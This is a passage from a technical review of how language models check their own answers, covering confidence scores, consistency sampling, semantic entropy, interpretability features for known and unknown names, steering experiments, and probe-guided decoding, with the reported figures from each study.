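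When Kadavath and colleagues tested their largest model, which had 52 billion weights, on trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. The raw values were less useful, because P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for most answers unless the prompt contained worked examples. Models of every size were better at sorting a smaller model's answers into right and wrong than their own, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. Showing the model five of its attempts before asking about one of them helped considerably with short answers, but less with long ones.

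The worked examples mainly improved calibration, which differs from discrimination. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given a confidence of 70% are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score can be calibrated. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A model that gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98% has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated.

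### Agreement between repeated answers

In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which has a model work through a problem several times and takes the most common final answer. The share of attempts that agree can also serve as a confidence score, as in the method that Altinisik and colleagues compared with VeriFY.

Counting matches works for short answers, but two biographies of the same person never match word for word. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore scored one sentence at a time. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then 20 more versions of each. For every sentence in the original passage, a model judged whether each of the 20 versions supported it:

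inconsistency = versions that do not support the sentence / all versions

The method assumes that details a model makes up will vary more between versions than facts it has learned. A sentence's score is the fraction of the 20 versions that don't support it, so a sentence supported by 14 of them scores 0.3. People checked all 1,908 sentences and labelled 27% accurate.

| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation with human ratings of passages |
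|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| Comparison with the real Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 73.1 | 85.9 |

The first two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100 is perfect. The 20 versions were almost as useful as the real article for finding false sentences, but the article was clearly better for confirming true ones. ChatGPT made the comparisons, so this was not strictly a self-check. In a smaller test with four versions, the correlation was 76.5 with ChatGPT as judge and 73.1 when GPT-3 judged its own text.

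Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. They first group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, which a second model decides. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

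semantic entropy = − Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and the answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1:

− (0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. A split of 7 and 3 gives 0.61. Self-consistency would assign 70% to both this split and the first one, but entropy also reflects how scattered the other answers are. These figures come from counting answers. The standard version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities and performs about equally well.

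Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and question set, using open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. P(True) was given worked examples with the right verdicts, so the comparison did not favour semantic entropy. But P(True) improved with model size, and all these models date from 2023, so the ranking may differ for current models. Semantic entropy also takes more computation, since it needs ten extra answers, while P(True) can work with one short prompt.

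The grouping sometimes fails. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### A comparison on small open models

When a model answers a question, it also computes a probability for its answer. Phalod tested whether a separate self-check is better than using that probability, with five open models on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

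Each answer option consists of several tokens, and there are two usual ways to combine their probabilities:

summed score = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ)

averaged score = summed score / n

An option with two tokens of probability 0.5 and 0.8 counts as 0.40 under the summed score and 0.63 under the averaged one. The summed score favours short options, and averaging is meant to correct for this. Phalod rescaled the options' values to add up to 1 and used the largest as the confidence. For the self-check, each model took the option with the best averaged score and then gave P(True) for it. These are the AUROC values:

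| Model | ARC, averaged | ARC, self-check | ARC, summed | TruthfulQA, averaged | TruthfulQA, self-check | TruthfulQA, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
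| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

The largest gain is Qwen-7B's rise from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge. However, the averaged score was easy to beat there because it was close to guessing for every model. The self-check also beats the summed score, a stronger baseline, on ARC-Challenge for Phi-2 and both Qwen models, but it does worse than the summed score on TruthfulQA for all five models. On TruthfulQA, it was also worse than the averaged score for three models, with the largest gaps for TinyLlama and DeepSeek.

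Phalod also calculated what share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 10%. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B could answer 46.3% using the self-check, 33.4% using the summed score and 0.9% using the averaged score. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it could answer 0.3% using the self-check, 11.8% using the summed score and 0.4% using the averaged score.

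The comparison with the summed score is not quite equal, because that score was also used to choose the answers it rated. With Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, the summed score had a lower AUROC than the self-check, but also a lower error rate when the model answered 80% of the questions (32.7% against 38.7%). More of the answers chosen with the summed score were probably right to begin with, so some of its advantage in error rates may come from better answers rather than a better estimate of confidence.

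Phalod tried two wordings of the self-check that differed only in the opening sentence. On ARC-Challenge, the choice of wording changed AUROC by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B's self-check was slightly better than the averaged score with one wording and clearly worse with the other. Two wordings are too few to show how large the effect can get.

The self-check ranked answers better but did not improve calibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are binned by confidence. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, it rose from 0.166 with the averaged score to 0.239 with the self-check. Software could use the self-check's P(True) to decide which answers to withhold, but users can't assume that a P(True) of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

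The two worst results are weak evidence about self-checks in general. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model got only about 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge to check with. The DeepSeek model had also learned to reason at length before answering, but Phalod took its answers and verdicts directly from the probabilities, without letting it reason first. The larger Qwen model was a better judge than the smaller one, which fits what Kadavath and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues found about size, so the exact figures probably understate what large models can do. Self-checks still need to be compared with the probabilities a model has already computed, whatever the model's size.

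### Why a stable answer can be false

The entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a split of 7, 2 and 1 gives 0.80 whether the seven answers are right or wrong. Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer. It is evidence that the answer is true only to the extent that the model's errors vary from sample to sample.

Many of a model's errors change from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues call wrong answers that depend on chance "confabulations". When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model has learned from false training data, which they say their method does not detect.

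A widely repeated falsehood, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, can therefore pass both kinds of check. All ten answers may contain it, so their entropy would be zero. P(True) is also likely to be high, because the texts that make the model likely to give the claim as an answer also make it likely to judge the claim true. For such a claim, passing both checks is hardly more reassuring than passing one.

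Agreement can also be low when every answer is right. A model asked to name a politician born in Boston could give ten different right answers, which would have the highest possible entropy for ten samples.

To test self-checks on facts a model has never seen, researchers need to know what was in its training text. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about that text and about later events, and had the models judge their own answers. They conclude that self-checks are reliable on content from training, where about 83% of verdicts were correct, but no better than chance on unseen content, where about 49% were correct.

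The detailed results support a weaker conclusion. On academic questions from the training text, the largest model answered 83.0% correctly, and 83.8% of its verdicts on those answers were correct. Approving every answer would have made 83.0% of its verdicts correct. The smallest model answered 75.5% correctly, but only 28.0% of its verdicts were correct, about what it would get by rejecting every answer. A tendency to reject answers would also explain why more of its verdicts (61.3%) were correct on unseen news questions, where most of its answers were wrong. These percentages mainly reflect how readily each model approves an answer. AUROC avoids this problem because a check that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5.

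### Stated confidence in frontier models

Developers of commercial models often hide the token probabilities, so users can only ask a model how confident it is. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Larger models do better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

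Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated confidence, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while a right one adds 0.01. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives an average score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Only a quarter of the questions tested factual recall, by asking for a word in a well-known book. The others covered spatial puzzles, calculations and things no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

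The same two leading models were badly calibrated on harder questions, so a good result on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a good one on another. Scale AI asks models to state their confidence in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the results from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 45.9% of the time and had a calibration error of 50%, about the same as if it had stated 96% confidence in every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34.4% of the time and had an error of 46%.

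More recent models differ in the direction of their errors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a story, scientific paper, Reddit comment or review. The task depends on what a model remembers about writers, but also on its ability to recognise a style.

| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Wrong at 80% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|
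| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 was underconfident. When its stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 86.6% of the time. The Gemini models were overconfident, and DeepSeek was severely so. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found the same contrast in a chart-reading quiz with slightly older models. Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 89.3%, and it was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, and it was right 84.3% of the time.

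Errors can be much larger when a model predicts whether it will solve a problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open problems in geometry. The model estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average and solved 10.3% of the problems. These were research problems, so the result is only weak evidence about factual recall.

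Reasoning models seem better than other models at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. But confidence can correlate strongly with accuracy and still always be too high. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models are still overconfident on factual questions, and points to training that rewards only right answers, which is much the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame for bluffing.

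*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined a model's token probabilities with the agreement between its repeated attempts. On a set of scientific claims, the combined score gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a calibration error of 12.9%, compared with 23.5% for the model's stated confidence.

How a model acts when unsure may matter more to users than its stated confidence. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks current models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Fable 5.2 is the most accurate, at 79%, but two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is next at 8%, so a model evidently does not need to know much to decline the questions it would get wrong.

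### What the scores do not explain

The scores differ in how well they meet the source condition, which requires a verdict to depend on recalled facts and not on how the draft is presented. Agreement meets it fairly well, because a model produces each new answer without seeing the draft. P(True) and stated confidence are more easily affected by presentation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate all four options of multiple-choice questions separately. The ratings should have added up to 100%, but they added up to between 135% and 243% when the prompt presented the options as the user's answers, and to between 198% and 315% when it presented them as the model's own. The facts were the same in both cases, so the label alone raised the confidence.

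P(True) can also be insensitive to a user's replies. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), it was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones but barely changed when the user agreed or asked again. It changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer. A small response to agreement is reasonable, since agreement adds no facts from the model's memory, but a contradiction may not add any either.

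The use condition is in doubt when the model, rather than outside software, decides whether to answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites a 2026 finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer will be right. Stated confidence may therefore reflect a decision the model has already made.

None of these scores includes reasons, so the report condition hardly applies to them. SelfCheckGPT can point to a doubtful sentence, and semantic entropy can list the competing answers, but neither explains why the model gives one answer over another. Suppose a model names Sidney Lumet as the director in all ten attempts, both for "12 Angry Men" and for the invented "20 Angry Men". The entropy is zero in both cases, although the first answer comes from a remembered fact and the second from a similar title.

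## Signals of knowledge inside the network

A model may process the titles of the real film and the invented one differently even if it names Sidney Lumet for both. Ferrando and colleagues found such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models at the last token of the title, before the models began answering. If a model uses this difference to decide whether to answer, it checks its own knowledge before drafting an answer. There is good evidence that such signals exist, but much weaker evidence that models rely on the particular ones researchers have identified.

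### Splitting activations into features

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token. Researchers usually look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of these numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds such directions automatically. It converts a model's activations x into a much longer list of feature values a₁, a₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

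x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here dⱼ is the direction for feature j, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in the rebuilt activations and for every feature that is not zero. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one often has a meaning that people can recognise. For example, one feature in Gemma is active on news reports that describe a cause or a person's condition as unknown. People infer these meanings from the texts that activate a feature, and training does not guarantee that the inferences are right.

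### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues had Gemma complete sentences about films, songs, cities and basketball players, and labelled each name as known or unknown by how many of its attributes the model got right. They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. For detecting unknown names, a feature's separation score is

s = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

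A feature's score for detecting unknown names is the share of unknown names on which it is active minus the share of known names, so a feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. For detecting known names, the subtraction is reversed. Because a feature might separate known from unknown films well but not cities, the ranking used each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name. It excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random text. The best features came from the middle layers.

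The top unknown-entity feature activates on "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan", while the top known-entity feature activates on "LeBron James" and "Michael Jordan". Ferrando and colleagues also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, these titles activated the unknown-entity features more often and the known-entity features less often.

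To see whether the features affect behaviour, they steered the model along a feature's direction d:

new x = x + αd

With α set between 400 and 550, the added part was about twice as large as the activations. On 100 questions about unknown names, steering with the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. It also made the model abstain on a question about a famous basketball player. In one example, steering with the known-entity feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but over all the questions it reduced abstentions only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

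Another experiment changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. The model then abstained much less often. This experiment provides a different kind of evidence from steering because it removes a signal instead of adding a very large one.

The features also seem to affect recall. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and some of the later heads in Gemma carry a name's attributes to the end of the question, where the answer starts. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names, so the feature may make the model both more likely to abstain and less able to retrieve an answer.

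Ferrando and colleagues found the features in Gemma before it had any chat training, yet steering with them changed how often the chat version declined to answer. This suggests that chat training trained the model to use a signal it already had.

A model can recognise a director's name and have learned a lot about the director, yet still give a wrong answer about one film. So Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones just before the answer begins. The best one in an earlier small Gemma model, a feature for unknown causes and conditions, reached an AUROC of 0.732. This is well above guessing, but the feature would miss many errors.

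The signals also had little influence on what Gemma said about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the entity features shifted that tendency only a little.

### A default refusal in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found with a different tool from the one Ferrando and colleagues used. The researchers trained a replacement model to imitate parts of the original using components that are easier to interpret, then traced which features contributed to a given output. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains this method.

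They found that abstaining is Claude's default behaviour:

1. A user's question activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about.
2. If the question contains a name that Claude knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, known-entity features also become active.
3. The known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers.
4. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, does not activate the known-entity features strongly enough, so Claude abstains.

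When the researchers activated the known-answer features artificially, or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, Claude said fairly consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person, the known-entity features may still suppress the default, leading Claude to make up a plausible answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one on image classification that he did not write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude abstain. The invented title "20 Angry Men" could cause the same error if it were familiar enough to a model.

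This mechanism is the closest thing to a self-check that researchers have traced inside a widely used chatbot, but it checks whether a name is familiar, not whether an answer is true. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. The interventions also generally required setting features to values far above those that occur on the original questions. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan.

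### Steering compared with natural values

Very strong steering can change behaviour through parts of the network that the feature does not normally affect. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore distinguish four claims about a feature:

- Association: its value differs between two kinds of input, such as known and unknown names.
- Control: changing its value changes the model's behaviour.
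- Sufficiency: giving it a value that occurs naturally on one kind of input reproduces the behaviour seen on that input.
- Use: the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it.

They tested the two entity features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. On 800 names, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.745. These results support the first claim.

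Steering confirmed the second. On 400 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-entity direction with α at 400 raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found nearly 100%, partly because they counted abstentions by searching for typical phrases. Che and Li would have reported 92.3% with that method, but they had GPT-5.6 Terra classify the answers instead, and its labels agreed well with human readers' labels.

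Che and Li then set the feature to an exact value on the last token of each name, and left the rest of the prompt alone. On 400 new questions, they compared a value near the top of the feature's natural range with the value that the steering produces:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Questions on which Gemma abstained |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (median 4.8, highest 31.7) | 37.0% |
| Set to 15.5, higher than about 95% of natural values | 38.5% |
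| Set to 117.8, the value reached by steering | 49.0% |

The high natural value changed abstention by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), which could be chance. The artificial value changed it by 12.0 points. It is fairer to compare these two figures with each other than with the 46-point effect of steering, which is larger partly because steering changed every token from the name to the end of the prompt rather than just one.

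The known-entity feature failed a similar test. Gemma answers questions about the game "Battlefield Play4Free" better when they use its full name than when they use the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs of a common and a rare name, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. When Che and Li copied all the activations at the common name into the rare-name question, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so the information that helped the model was present at the name but not carried by this feature.

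A failure to find an effect could also mean the method is too weak. Che and Li checked this with a direction associated with refusing instructions. Setting it to its natural average for refusals raised refusals by 29 points, so changes within the natural range can have large effects.

### Installation, removal and rescue

To test sufficiency and use more directly, Che and Li matched questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones and exchanged the value of a feature between them. Write A(known) and A(unknown) for the shares of the two kinds of question on which the model abstains. The two exchanges then give

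installation = [A(known, with the value from unknown) − A(known)] / [A(unknown) − A(known)]

removal = [A(unknown) − A(unknown, with the value from known)] / [A(unknown) − A(known)]

The installation score measures sufficiency, and a score of 1 means that copying the value reproduces the whole natural difference in abstention. The removal score measures how much the model uses the value, and a score of 1 means that the difference disappears when the value is removed.

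Rescue is another test of whether the model uses a feature. The experimenter changes an early layer in a way that lowers both the feature's value and the rate of abstention, then restores the feature's original value in a later layer while leaving the early change in place. The rescue score is the share of lost abstentions that return. A high score means that the early change affected behaviour mainly through this feature.

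Che and Li also tested broader directions, which they computed by subtracting the average activations for known names from those for unknown names, or the reverse. Such a direction can include information that a sparse autoencoder splits among many features. For comparison, they tested a set of 147 features that a tiny model, Pythia-70M, uses to choose between singular and plural verbs.

| Signal | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
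|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Broad direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Broad direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Gemma abstained on 30.4% of questions about known names and 58.1% of those about unknown names. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value shifted the abstention rate by only about an eighth of that difference. The experiment had just 148 pairs of questions, so the estimates for both features are imprecise. The 95% interval for the unknown-entity feature's installation score runs from −0.10 to 0.34, and the one for the known-entity feature's removal score from 0.00 to 0.39. Either feature could still play a moderate role, but there is no sign that either one accounts for most of the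 behaviour.

The broad direction in Llama gave a very different result. Llama abstained on 30.0% of questions about known names and 74.8% of questions about unknown names. Setting the direction to its natural value for an unknown name raised abstention on known names to 70.0%, nearly closing the gap. Removing the direction lowered abstention on unknown names only to 71.8%. In Gemma, removal had a larger effect than installing the value.

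Llama's results may be due to redundancy. If several signals can each make the model abstain, adding one is enough to cause abstention, but removing one leaves the others in place. Gemma's reverse pattern could arise if several signals have to occur together. Removing any one of them would then prevent abstention, but adding one would not produce it. Che and Li did not test these explanations directly, but they cite earlier findings that later parts of a network can compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier part.

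Editing a single token can also miss much of a signal's effect. In the experiment on refusing instructions, removing the direction at one token in one layer lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it from every token and layer lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues blocked the unknown-entity direction throughout the network, so the drop in abstentions they found is consistent with the weak removal scores.

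The installation and rescue scores also depend on how an experimenter writes a value into the network, so they don't describe the feature alone. With a second procedure that matched the requested feature values more exactly, the installation score for the grammar features fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and the rescue score fell from 0.88 to 0.56.

These experiments show that strong steering with a feature can change a model's behaviour without proving that the model normally uses that feature. Models may still have a signal for familiar names and use it. The Llama result is some of the best evidence that such a signal can make a model abstain, because it needed no artificial values. The two Gemma features probably capture only a small part of whatever the model uses.

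Che and Li did not test Anthropic's circuits, which involve groups of features in a different model. But the evidence for those circuits also relies partly on artificially strong interventions, so the same doubt applies until someone tests them with natural values. The doubt also applies to the experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence. That experiment shows that the model can act on a confidence signal, but steering alone cannot show how much it does so in ordinary use.

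### Detecting an invented name without acting on it

A model can also contain a nearly perfect signal that something is invented and still make up answers about it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things to Gemma 2 2B. A probe separated the two kinds perfectly from the fifth layer onwards, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

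The probe may succeed partly because many of the names sound invented. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a single attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

Galeone and colleagues compared the direction that detects invented names with a direction that makes the model decline to answer. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these two were only weakly related. A second detecting direction, computed from the difference in average activations, also separated the names perfectly. Adding it to the activations made the model decline to answer less often.

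They then turned the first detecting direction by 15° towards the declining one and steered the model with the result. On 30 questions with obviously invented names, abstention rose from 40% to 73%. On 30 questions with more plausible invented names, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", it rose from 13% to 60%. The steering caused one new failure among 55 questions about real things.

Turning the direction may have contributed little to this result, which came from a comparison with an unsteered model. In a preliminary trial with 20 invented names, the model abstained on 17 when steered with the original direction and on 18 when steered with the turned one.

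The angle does not determine how a model behaves, either. It was nearly as wide in Llama 3.2 1B, which declined to answer every question about an invented name. Galeone and colleagues conclude that Llama must use a mechanism that their directions do not capture. As in Che and Li's results, the signal that researchers can read most easily is not necessarily the one the model acts on.

### Reading whether an answer is right

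Researchers can use a probe to judge a particular answer, as Gekhman and colleagues did in *Inside-Out*. A long response contains many words that have no bearing on whether it is correct, so it matters which tokens the probe reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) describes probes that read the exact answer within a response, such as "Sidney Lumet" in "The film was directed by Sidney Lumet, who also made Network". The probes use the first and last tokens of the exact answer and the tokens just before and after it.

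Researchers have to find those tokens before they can apply the probe, and the 2024 study used simple rules and a language model to find them. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which builds on that work, GPT-4o located them with about 97% accuracy. A probe of this kind therefore often depends on outside help to find the tokens, even though the information it reads comes from the model being probed.

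Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DSVD*, tested whether activations reveal more about an error before or after the model has answered. They trained probes on Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023. One set read the activations for the question alone, and the other read those for the response. These are the AUROC values:

| Questions | Before the response | After the response |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 0.649 | 0.872 |
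| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.630 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.683 | 0.757 |

The probes did better after the response than before it on all three datasets. This supports the idea behind self-checking, that a model can compare a draft with its knowledge in a way it can't before the draft exists. The gain was largest on SciQ and smallest on TriviaQA, the dataset that most directly tests recall of obscure facts. CoQA supplies the passage that contains the answer, so it hardly tests parametric knowledge.

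A probe could also learn to use clues in a response that have little to do with recalled facts, such as hesitant wording or an answer of the wrong kind. Its AUROC therefore measures discrimination but does not establish the source condition, which requires the verdict to depend on what the model recalls.

### Correcting an error during generation

Guo and colleagues used such probes to build Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, which checks a response while the model is still writing it. Suppose the user asks which country Fullers Bridge is in. The model begins to write that it is in New Zealand, but the bridge is in Sydney. The method then works as follows:

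1. For each new token, small probes on every layer estimate the probability that an error starts there.
2. If this probability exceeds 0.5 for any of the last ten tokens, the software deletes those ten tokens.
3. The model generates five alternative continuations of up to 20 tokens each.
4. The software keeps the continuation with the best score, and the model goes on from there.

The second step deliberately includes a delay because a reader who has seen only "located in New" cannot yet tell whether the next word will be "Zealand" or "South". Guo and colleagues also found that the probes tended to locate an error slightly after it began.

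To train the probes, they needed to know where each error started. They had the model answer questions from EntityQuestions and compared its responses with the reference answers. For a wrong response, they calculated how probable the reference answer would have been as the continuation at each position:

S(i) = log p(reference answer | question and response up to position i)

They marked the position with the highest S(i) as the start of the error, because that was where the model came closest to giving the right answer but wrote something else. In the bridge example, this would probably be just after "located in", where "Australia" could have followed. They trained the probes on every token up to that point and none after it.

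The score in the fourth step combines how probable the model finds a continuation with the probes' estimates:

score = Σ [log p(t) − 0.1 × log h(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t, and h(t) is the estimated probability of an error at that token. A token with h = 0.1 gains about 0.22 over one with h = 0.9, the same gain it would get from a 25% higher probability, so the estimates matter mainly when two continuations are otherwise close.

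Guo and colleagues compared the method with ordinary generation, in which the model always takes its most probable token. The first three columns give the percentage of right answers, and the last gives a score for the factual precision of biographies:

| Model | StrategyQA | SciQ | EntityQuestions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.6 → 67.7 | 59.8 → 61.8 | 29.3 → 30.7 | 32.6 → 33.3 |
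| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 → 77.7 | 65.1 → 66.4 | 36.6 → 37.1 | 35.9 → 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6 → 78.7 | 72.0 → 72.7 | 26.1 → 26.9 | 25.6 → 28.1 |

Most figures improved by less than two points. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 36.9% to 56.3% for Llama 2, but only from 61.8% to 64.5% for Llama 3, and it fell slightly for Qwen. The large gain for the oldest model may therefore be weak evidence about current ones.

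Two variations show which parts of the method matter. In one, the software ignored the probes when it chose among the continuations, which lowered the results by at most 1.2 points. In the other, instead of using the probes, it went back whenever the model's two most probable next tokens were close in probability. Most of the gains disappeared, and Llama 2's accuracy on SciQ fell to 58.4%, below that of ordinary generation. The probes therefore seem to detect something more useful than uncertainty about the next word. A version that went back equally often but at random points would have tested this more directly.

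The method adds little time because the probes reuse activations that the model has already computed. Time per token rose by about 5% when the software found no errors, and by about 20% when it went back ten times. Self-Refine, in which the model writes a critique and then a new answer, took more than five times as long as ordinary generation.

This method meets the use condition by design, because the software acts on the probes' results whether or not the model would have. The report condition does not apply, because the user sees the revised text without any account of the check.

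The corrected text can still be wrong. When Guo and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B who wrote the play "A Disappearing Number", it first named Rachel Portman. After going back, it correctly named Simon McBurney, but added that he had created the play with "the mathematician and writer" Ruth Prawer Jhabvala, who was a novelist and had no part in it.

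## Do written checks change the answer?

When software acts on a probe's output, the check affects the answer by design, but a check that a model writes in its chain of thought may have no effect. The answer may already be fixed before the model writes "let me verify". Researchers test for this by changing the written text to see whether the answer changes, or by reading the model's activations to find when the answer first appears in them.

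### Cutting the reasoning short

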